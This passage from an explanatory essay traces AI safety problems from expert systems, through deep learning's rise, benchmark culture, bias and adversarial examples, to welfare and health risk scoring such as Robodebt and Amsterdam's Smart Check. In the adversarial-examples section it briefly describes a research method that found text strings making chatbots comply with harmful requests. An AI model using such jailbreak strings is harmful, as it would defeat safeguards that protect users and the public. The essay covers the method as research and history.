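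Checking the rules for errors became harder as systems grew. XCON grew from fewer than 800 rules to more than 6,000 by 1987, and about half of them changed every year. With 6,000 rules there are about 18 million pairs that might conflict (6,000 × 5,999 ÷ 2), and some conflicts appear only when several rules fire in sequence. Safety work on this problem began before the boom peaked. In 1982 Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe at Stanford described a program that checked the rules of a cancer-treatment adviser for contradictions, redundancies and missing cases. But such a program compares the rules only with one another, so it would not have caught Mycin's cholera error if every rule about tetracycline was consistent with the rest.

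Liability was unclear because many people contributed to each answer. A harmful recommendation could be the fault of the specialist who supplied a rule, the programmer who encoded it, the firm that sold the system or the user who applied it to the wrong case. In the United States, liability depended largely on whether a court would treat the program as a product or a service. The seller of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, but someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. Developers often presented medical systems as advisers to doctors, which left the final decision, and much of the legal risk, with the doctor.

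The early-1990s peak in safety papers on knowledge representation came after the market had already collapsed.

### The return of neural networks

The controversy reopened in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with several layers. In such a network, an error at the output does not show which earlier weight caused it. With hard thresholds, a small change to a weight usually makes no difference to the answer, so trial and error gives little guidance either. Their method, *backpropagation*, replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight has a measurable effect. It then carries the error backwards through the network to work out each weight's share of the blame:

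change in earlier weight = learning rate × output error signal × connecting weight × slope of the curve × input

Suppose the error signal at the output is 0.2, the connecting weight is 0.5, the slope at the intermediate unit is 0.25, and the input is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the earlier weight rises by 0.0125. Repeating this step over many examples trains all the layers together. The rule generalises the one Widrow's group devised in 1960.

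A network trained this way learned XOR after 2,232 rounds. Papert wrote that believers could take this as proof that networks were alive, and sceptics could take it as proof that they were barely alive. He and Minsky still doubted that such results would extend to hard problems.

According to figures collected by Olazaran, neural network research grew from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A 1985 meeting on neural networks drew 60 people, and the first big international conference, in 1987, drew 1,500. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, commissioned a study that proposed spending $390 million over eight years. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, partly to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other methods. By the mid-1990s, according to Cardon and colleagues, neural networks had overtaken symbolic AI in scientific citations.

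### What an observer could have foreseen

Someone in 1970 who judged by funding and the leading laboratories would have expected symbolic AI to be in wide use by 2000. They would have been right about the next fifteen years of research and the first AI products that businesses bought, but they would have missed the bust and a modest success for neural networks. Widrow's learning rule worked well for cleaning up signals on telephone lines, and by the end of the 1980s even the cheapest modems contained a chip that used it. Each chip was in effect a neural network with a single unit, though few of its users would have called it AI.

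By 1985 the warnings about expert systems were public, so an observer could reasonably have predicted their collapse. Predicting what would be in wide use by 2015 was much harder. Papert, who knew both fields well, recalled that in late 1985 he would not have believed neural networks were about to become the main topic of debate in AI. Even in 1988 he expected neither approach to win outright. That year a DARPA research director called the agency's programme a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems, and conceded that the theory was not good enough to support this belief. The belief proved correct, but only after more than twenty years and with the help of graphics chips, which nobody was then making for this purpose.

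Researchers had known since the early 1960s that networks with several layers could compute things that single-layer networks could not, and that making them practical would require a training method and cheaper computing. Computing had been getting cheaper for decades, so an observer in 1985 could have predicted that neural networks would become a serious rival to symbolic AI if somebody found a way to train multilayer networks, but not when.

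That would have been enough to justify some early safety work on neural networks. Little of the work on expert systems had much *transfer*, the degree to which safety work on one technique remains useful for another. A program that looks for contradictions between written rules cannot check a neural network, because a list of weights contains no written rules to compare. Only the questions about use carried over: how a system behaves on cases its builders did not expect, and who is liable when its advice does harm.

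## Deep learning after 2012: chips, benchmarks and company money

Deep learning became the dominant technique in AI after 2012. That year, a many-layered neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below any rival's. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning and treats 2013 as the first year of that shift.

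AlexNet contained few new ideas. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call its design nearly identical to LeCun's 1989 network, but AlexNet had 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. Networks could grow that much because researchers now had suitable chips and a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest persuaded researchers because the field already judged methods by their test scores. Large technology companies then paid for still larger networks.

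### Graphics chips

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplication. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for each example, and none of them depends on the result of another. A computer's central processor (CPU) handles complicated sequences of instructions well, but it does only a few things at a time and loses time moving numbers to and from memory. A graphics processing unit (GPU), designed for video games and film effects, does thousands of simple calculations at once.

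*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, a second team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Backpropagation and layered networks for images both existed by the 1980s, but researchers took another three decades to widely accept deep networks. Hooker attributes much of that delay to unsuitable hardware. Some groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was too little demand to fund better versions. Sales to gamers funded the development of GPUs, which researchers later used to train neural networks.

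GPUs suited neural networks by luck at first, but manufacturers now design chips for these networks. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and makes money only if its use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build for models that companies already run. Hooker says this hurt capsule networks, which are meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips built for ordinary networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which suit current chips so well that researchers may neglect alternatives.

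In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues measured how often AI software fails, and how much it slows down, outside the usual combination of chip and software. They sampled more than 60 functions, the building blocks of AI programs, from each of three popular software libraries and ran them on a GPU and on a TPU, a chip that Google designed for neural networks. Of the functions from PyTorch, one of the libraries, 44% failed partly or completely on the TPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that they could time on both chips, 35 ran more than ten times slower on the TPU, and one sorting function took about 6,000 times as long. Convolution, the basic operation of image networks like AlexNet, slowed down least, by a factor of about 1.5.

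JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, worked almost completely on both chips, so good engineering can remove much of the difficulty of moving between them. But a researcher with an unusual idea rarely has engineers to adapt the software. Even among PyTorch's 20 most-used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. The tests were short, so fixed overhead such as preparing code for the TPU may account for part of the slowdown.

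### Ranking by accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to score and rank systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts: a prediction task, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard.

Koch and Peterson trace the practice to DARPA, which had funded symbolic AI for decades with few ways to judge the results. Their 45 interviews include some with officials who introduced the new system. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program whose method linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a rule-based program from Carnegie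 Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical program won decisively.

Benchmarks soon spread to other areas of AI, and a top score became almost a requirement for publication at leading conferences. For two decades this did not favour any one technique, because with small datasets and slow computers, several kinds of method scored about equally well. Reviewers also valued mathematical guarantees and methods that could learn from few examples.

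In Koch and Peterson's account, deep learning and the ranking system strengthened each other, which ended this balance. Larger networks scored higher, so the safest way to get published was to enlarge or adjust an existing network. Larger networks were also harder to analyse mathematically, so researchers relied even more on scores. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related paper, calls this mutual reinforcement a "symbiosis". Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, a field organised around a single approach, in this case building ever-larger networks.

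To test this account, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson treat this as a decline because the field as a whole was growing fast. The word "monoculture" suggests a stronger result, since the other approaches lost only their share of the field. The counts also cannot show that ranking by accuracy caused the change. Koch and Peterson base that claim on the interviews and the order of events.

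A ranking can also depend on luck. *Position* (2026) cites research in which the choice of test set often affected which method won more than the methods themselves did. This is a good reason to distrust small leads, but luck could hardly explain AlexNet's ten-point lead.

### Company money

Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and bought the start-up DeepMind in 2014. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. Both companies collected enormous amounts of data from their users, and better predictions improved their services and advertising. Larger networks were also a fairly safe investment. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because it reliably brought some improvement, while nobody could plan an intellectual breakthrough.

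The best-known measurements of the shift come from a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces the article.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
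| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Time in the lead on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

Ahmed and colleagues used a model's size as a rough measure of the computing power behind it. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

Companies still build most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and five with universities, and universities built one alone. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, partly for setting records, so the list favours organisations with the money to do so. Hardware supply is also concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity.

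The movement of researchers into industry has eased slightly. Stanford HAI reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024, and 31.59% to academia. The number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth went to academia.

### Whether research narrowed

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos used software to sort AI papers from a large preprint archive into 557 topics. On two of their three measures, the diversity of topics rose strongly after 2012 but stagnated from 2017. The third, which ignores how many papers each topic attracts, levelled off at a different time.

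The early rise does not fit the simple story that deep learning crowded everything else out. But Klinger and colleagues counted topics, while Koch and Peterson counted techniques. Researchers can apply the same technique to tumours, traffic and translation, so a field can cover more topics while its methods become more alike.

Klinger and colleagues also found that company research covered a narrower range of topics than other research in samples of equal size. When they compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published, companies were narrower in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five of those were statistically significant. The narrowest organisations included Stanford and MIT as well as Google and Microsoft, so company ownership cannot fully explain the difference. Company papers are influential, however. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an estimate by Klinger and colleagues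 that company papers receive about twice as many citations as others.

Newer evidence points more clearly towards narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers have become more similar in topic, while those in physics and mathematics have not. It attributes this to researchers concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Deep learning has also spread to other sciences. According to *From inference to prediction* (2026), research using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, while traditional regression methods have stagnated or fallen behind.

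### The case that deep learning won on merit

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a different explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This helps for a while, but general methods that use far more computation then overtake those programs, as happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, the methods that win in the long run are those that keep improving as they get more of it. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

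Much of the history above supports Sutton. Statistical speech recognition beat hand-written rules in the 1980s, long before anyone trained networks on GPUs or technology companies dominated the field. Neural networks were also out of favour when AlexNet won. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says minds began to change only after striking benchmark results. On this view, ranking methods by accuracy helped researchers overcome a prejudice. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likewise calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking. Deep learning then won in speech, vision and translation, which had separate datasets and expert communities.

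Even neural networks' match with GPUs may count as merit. Single processors had almost stopped getting faster by the mid-2000s, so to use much more computation, a method had to run in parallel. Neural networks could do this better than most of their rivals.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that the successful networks also contain human knowledge. Image networks like AlexNet apply the same filters across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object's position doesn't change what it is. Brooks thought that human ingenuity had moved from writing rules to designing networks and collecting data.

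Most of the familiar facts fit both explanations. The observations that could separate them require experiments that few people have run.

| Observation | If the hardware decided it | If deep learning uses computation better |
|---|---|---|
| Networks take the lead once GPUs are available | Expected | Expected |
| Companies invest in larger networks | Expected | Expected |
| Rivals get equally good chips, software and funding | They catch up | They stay behind |
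| Networks run on chips that do not suit them | They lose their lead | They keep it, at a higher cost |

Google's cat network provides a little evidence about the last row. It worked on 16,000 CPU cores that were poorly suited to the task, which suggests that GPUs made large networks cheaper but weren't needed to make them work. The third row is harder to test, because companies rarely pay to develop chips for an idea that is losing to its rivals. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware.

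On present evidence, merit best explains why neural networks overtook the leading methods of 2011, if merit means accuracy. Hardware best explains why this happened in 2012 rather than years earlier, and may also explain why some kinds of network did better than others. Neither explanation shows that accuracy was the right thing to measure.

### What the scores left out

A medical example from the 1990s shows the danger of choosing a model by accuracy alone. Researchers compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based system trained on the same data had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Patients with asthma had survived more often because doctors gave them intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. The network had probably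 learned the same pattern, but nobody could tell from its weights. According to Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, the team judged the network too risky and chose a less accurate model that people could read.

Today's networks are far larger and harder to interpret. Koch and Peterson quote Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, who jokingly attributed the success of some new network components to "divine benevolence". When other researchers complained in 2017 that the field had turned into alchemy, LeCun answered that rejecting working methods because theory cannot yet explain them is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. That is a reasonable defence of using such methods in research, but it is less reassuring in a hospital, where staff need to know when a method will stop working. Secrecy adds to the problem. Stanford HAI found that developers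 withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

A single accuracy score can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose a test contains 900 faces from group A and 100 from group B. One program gets 1% of group A and 20% of group B wrong, which makes 29 errors and an accuracy of 97.1%. Another gets 3% of each group wrong, which makes 30 errors and an accuracy of 97.0%. The first program ranks higher on the leaderboard, although its error rate on group B is nearly seven times that of the second.

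Commercial products had gaps like this. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly judged two photographs to show the same person 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in China had no such gap for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the technique.

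### The dispute over adversarial examples

Adversarial examples drew far more attention from researchers. They work because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a unit in a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the total by 10 (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01). A person would hardly notice the difference, but the network may now label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

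After researchers described adversarial examples in 2013, thousands of papers followed. Many used the same rules: the attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount and do nothing else. Every defence could be scored under these rules, so researchers could compete as they did on ImageNet. This probably helped make the topic popular. Klinger and colleagues found that companies were over-represented in this research.

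Justin Gilmer and colleagues criticised the rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that researchers should also prepare for future threats, but argued that anyone presenting such work as security research should describe at least one plausible situation in which the rules would apply.

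Other researchers defended the work on different grounds. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that security is only one reason to study adversarial examples, which also show how a system behaves in the worst case. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued the same year that networks are fooled because they rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. If so, the attacks reveal something about how networks learn, even if no criminal ever uses them. Neither argument contradicts Gilmer and colleagues, who objected to papers that claimed to improve security.

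A more direct reply is that a defence that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Most early defences did fail against tiny changes. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences just accepted by a leading conference, and broke six completely and a seventh partly. But a network that withstands tiny changes may still miss a stop sign with a bag over it.

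Later evidence supports both sides. In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing websites that had got past a commercial detector, and found that the criminals had used simple tricks rather than mathematically calculated changes. But in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted the mathematics of adversarial examples to find strings of text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. This attack was realistic, because a chatbot's user can type anything. The method also worked on a new kind of system, but the limit on pixel changes that researchers had built so many defences around was of no use there.

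### What people knew before AlexNet

Researchers had studied all three problems before AlexNet's win in 2012. They were extracting readable rules from neural networks in the 1990s and studying how spammers evade filters by 2004. Earlier in 2012, Brendan Klare and colleagues reported that face recognition systems were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Little of this work affected which methods the field preferred, because none of it counted towards a benchmark score.

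In 2011 there was some reason to expect neural networks to succeed, because those trained on GPUs were already winning smaller image-recognition contests. Most experts still preferred other methods. It was easier to predict that the winning technique would be chosen for its accuracy, and that nobody would have checked whether people could understand it, whether it failed some groups more than others, or how it held up under attack. Safety researchers could have prepared for that without knowing which technique would win. For example, measuring errors separately for each group requires only a classifier's answers, so a test designed in 2011 for support vector machines, then among the leading methods, would have worked just as well on AlexNet.

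## Risk scoring in public administration

While AI researchers competed to build larger neural networks, governments and hospitals were sorting people with much simpler methods, some of which a clerk could do by hand. Using these methods, officials demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it, and hospitals overlooked patients who needed help.

### How a risk score works

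A risk score ranks people by how likely some outcome is, such as an error in a benefits claim. Suppose a city gives an application 30 points for a missing document, 25 for an earlier overpayment and 15 for a recent change of address, and investigates anyone with 50 points or more. The city would investigate an applicant with a missing document and an earlier overpayment, who scores 55, but not one with a missing document and a new address, who scores 45.

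Staff can choose the points in a risk score from experience, or a statistical program can calculate them from past cases, as lenders have done since the 1950s. Amsterdam and Leiden used a "Fraud Scorecard" that dated back more than 20 years and counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

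Even a fairly accurate score flags mostly innocent people when the outcome it predicts is rare. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a score might catch 24 of them and also flag 97 of the 970 honest ones. Investigators would then open 121 cases, about 80% of them on honest applicants. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest applicants but miss more fraud, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision as well as a technical one.

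### Robodebt: dividing by 26

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt, a scheme based on automated arithmetic rather than machine learning, to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how a program divided a person's yearly earnings from tax records evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the original report was right or receive a debt.

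Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight without work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the supposed overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although the person owes nothing. The department also added a 10% penalty to many debts, which would bring the total to A$6,435.

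Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many welfare recipients have irregular earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The law also required officials to use a person's actual income in each fortnight.

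barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces the overview of the royal commission's report on the Robodebt scheme. Officials had compared tax and welfare records for years, but had treated discrepancies only as a reason to investigate further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on income averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

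The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Finding the error did not require new research. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. Newspapers were reporting false debts by December 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and in April 2017 accepted that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled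 the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Members of a review tribunal also rejected debts based on averaging. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and its Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not prove a debt.

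Robodebt was part of a budget package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The latest settlement divides A$475 million among about 125,000 people. Beach (2026), the judge who approved it, called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

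### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this "risk classification model", which adjusted its own scoring as it processed more cases. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that people without it received higher risk scores.

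According to the Pulitzer Center article, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that practice for years. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Journalists and members of parliament pursued the parents' complaints, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

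Not all 35,000 accusations can be attributed to the model. Amnesty International's FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The model helped to choose whose claims officials examined. The officials and the repayment rules then determined how much a suspicion cost the family. With milder rules, the same biased model would still have discriminated, but far fewer people would have gone bankrupt.

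### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

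The software used insurance records, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the score where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups, but hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of illnesses. Likely reasons include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. A program that predicts spending correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients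 are.

Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because they had information that companies seldom reveal: the software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict. They then trained three programs of their own on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
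|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome the model predicts almost doubled the share of Black patients, with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting cost. The study's best-known estimate is larger, with the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients, based on illnesses recorded during the year itself. A real program could not know about those illnesses in advance, so the table better indicates what a hospital could achieve.

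Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a score that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who asked what "cost" measured could have predicted the direction of the error, though not its size.

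### Why these systems spread

In each case, an institution chose the system and other people bore the consequences of its mistakes. Robodebt's savings depended on removing compliance officers from the process, so the department cut costs by eliminating the checks that would have caught false debts. According to barnoldlaw's copy of the overview, the department also left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online.

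Procurement had a similar effect on the health software. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost. As with ImageNet, the comparison was based on what was easy to score. A hospital that used it to choose the top-ranked product would have bought software that predicted cost very well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Legal duties also create demand for risk scoring. A welfare agency has to check claims and recover overpayments whether or not it has good tools. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home, so a score that was expected to reduce investigations could seem humane as well as cheap.

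The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining). Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, which loses the company a customer, but a person on benefits has no other government to claim from. Officials and doctors may ignore a tool they distrust, and interview research has explored why, but the people it scores do not have that choice. Under Robodebt, a person who did not reply could receive a debt automatically. Patients whom the health software ranked too low had little chance to complain, because they had no reason to know that they had been scored.

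Arthur and Bass modelled adoption by users who decide one at a time, which lets the unconvinced wait and see. A government department can instead enrol everyone with one decision. Robodebt went from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, so there was no slow early part of the S-curve in which to discover the flaw.

People cannot always avoid risk scoring in markets either. A borrower can refuse one bank but will struggle to avoid credit scores altogether. Rights of appeal help, but Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of research on welfare recipients, reports that the prospect of an appeal raised recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

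### Amsterdam's attempt to do it fairly

Amsterdam tried to learn from these scandals. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city hired outside experts, tested the program for bias, and listed it in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who asked the city to stop. They argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

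Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details. Smart Check used 15 features, none of them gender or nationality, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns from past cases but builds its score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised it. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, calculated several measures of fairness for the first version:

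| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Most of these figures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch. Such conflicts are common when two groups have different rates of faulty applications. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B file faulty applications. In each group, the program catches half the faulty applications, and half its flags are wrong. It then wrongly flags 100 of A's 800 blameless applicants (12.5%) but only 50 of B's 900 (5.6%). Several researchers proved around 2016 that no imperfect score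 can equalise all these measures at once when the underlying rates differ. A more accurate model can sometimes improve several measures together, though it cannot remove every gap. Lighthouse therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom it wrongly flagged, because it most wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. In training, it gave less weight to past faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to their sound ones. On test data, this almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened the gap between full-time parents and others.

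The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the program in 2023. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The program wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

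Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and some of it may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the program wrongly flagged one in six people, a gap of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in 13. But the city could not show that the program was fair, and it ended the pilot in November 2023 after spending roughly €500,000.

Critics took the result as proof that no such system can be fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out to the journalists that the city had gone back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Both sides have a point, but the pilot worked well as a test. Amsterdam set out what would count as failure, tested for it and stopped after 1,600 applications. Australia, by contrast, launched its online system nationally without properly evaluating its pilots.

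### The rules in 2026

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that decide who receives public benefits as "high-risk" and imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

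A Dutch commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them.

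### Whether any of this is AI safety

It is largely fair to say that Robodebt, which divided a salary by 26, was not artificial intelligence and that safety researchers should leave it to lawyers and auditors. The guidance on the AI Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a European Robodebt would probably not be subject to the Act's high-risk duties. Someone needed to act on the 2014 legal advice about the scheme, and better machine learning would not have made that happen.

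The objection is weaker for the other systems. The Dutch model and Smart Check learned from data. The health software shows a problem that safety researchers study in far more advanced systems, in which a program optimizes a measurable proxy at the expense of the intended goal. In this case, researchers could measure the harm to real patients and test a remedy. Robodebt is still useful as evidence about institutions, because an agency that ignores its own lawyers' advice about simple division may also ignore engineers' advice about a neural network.

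A narrower version of the objection is that studying welfare scores teaches researchers little about how to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. Those who worry mainly about that risk can reasonably work on other things, but this doesn't justify measuring the field's importance by its most advanced techniques alone.

### What practitioners use

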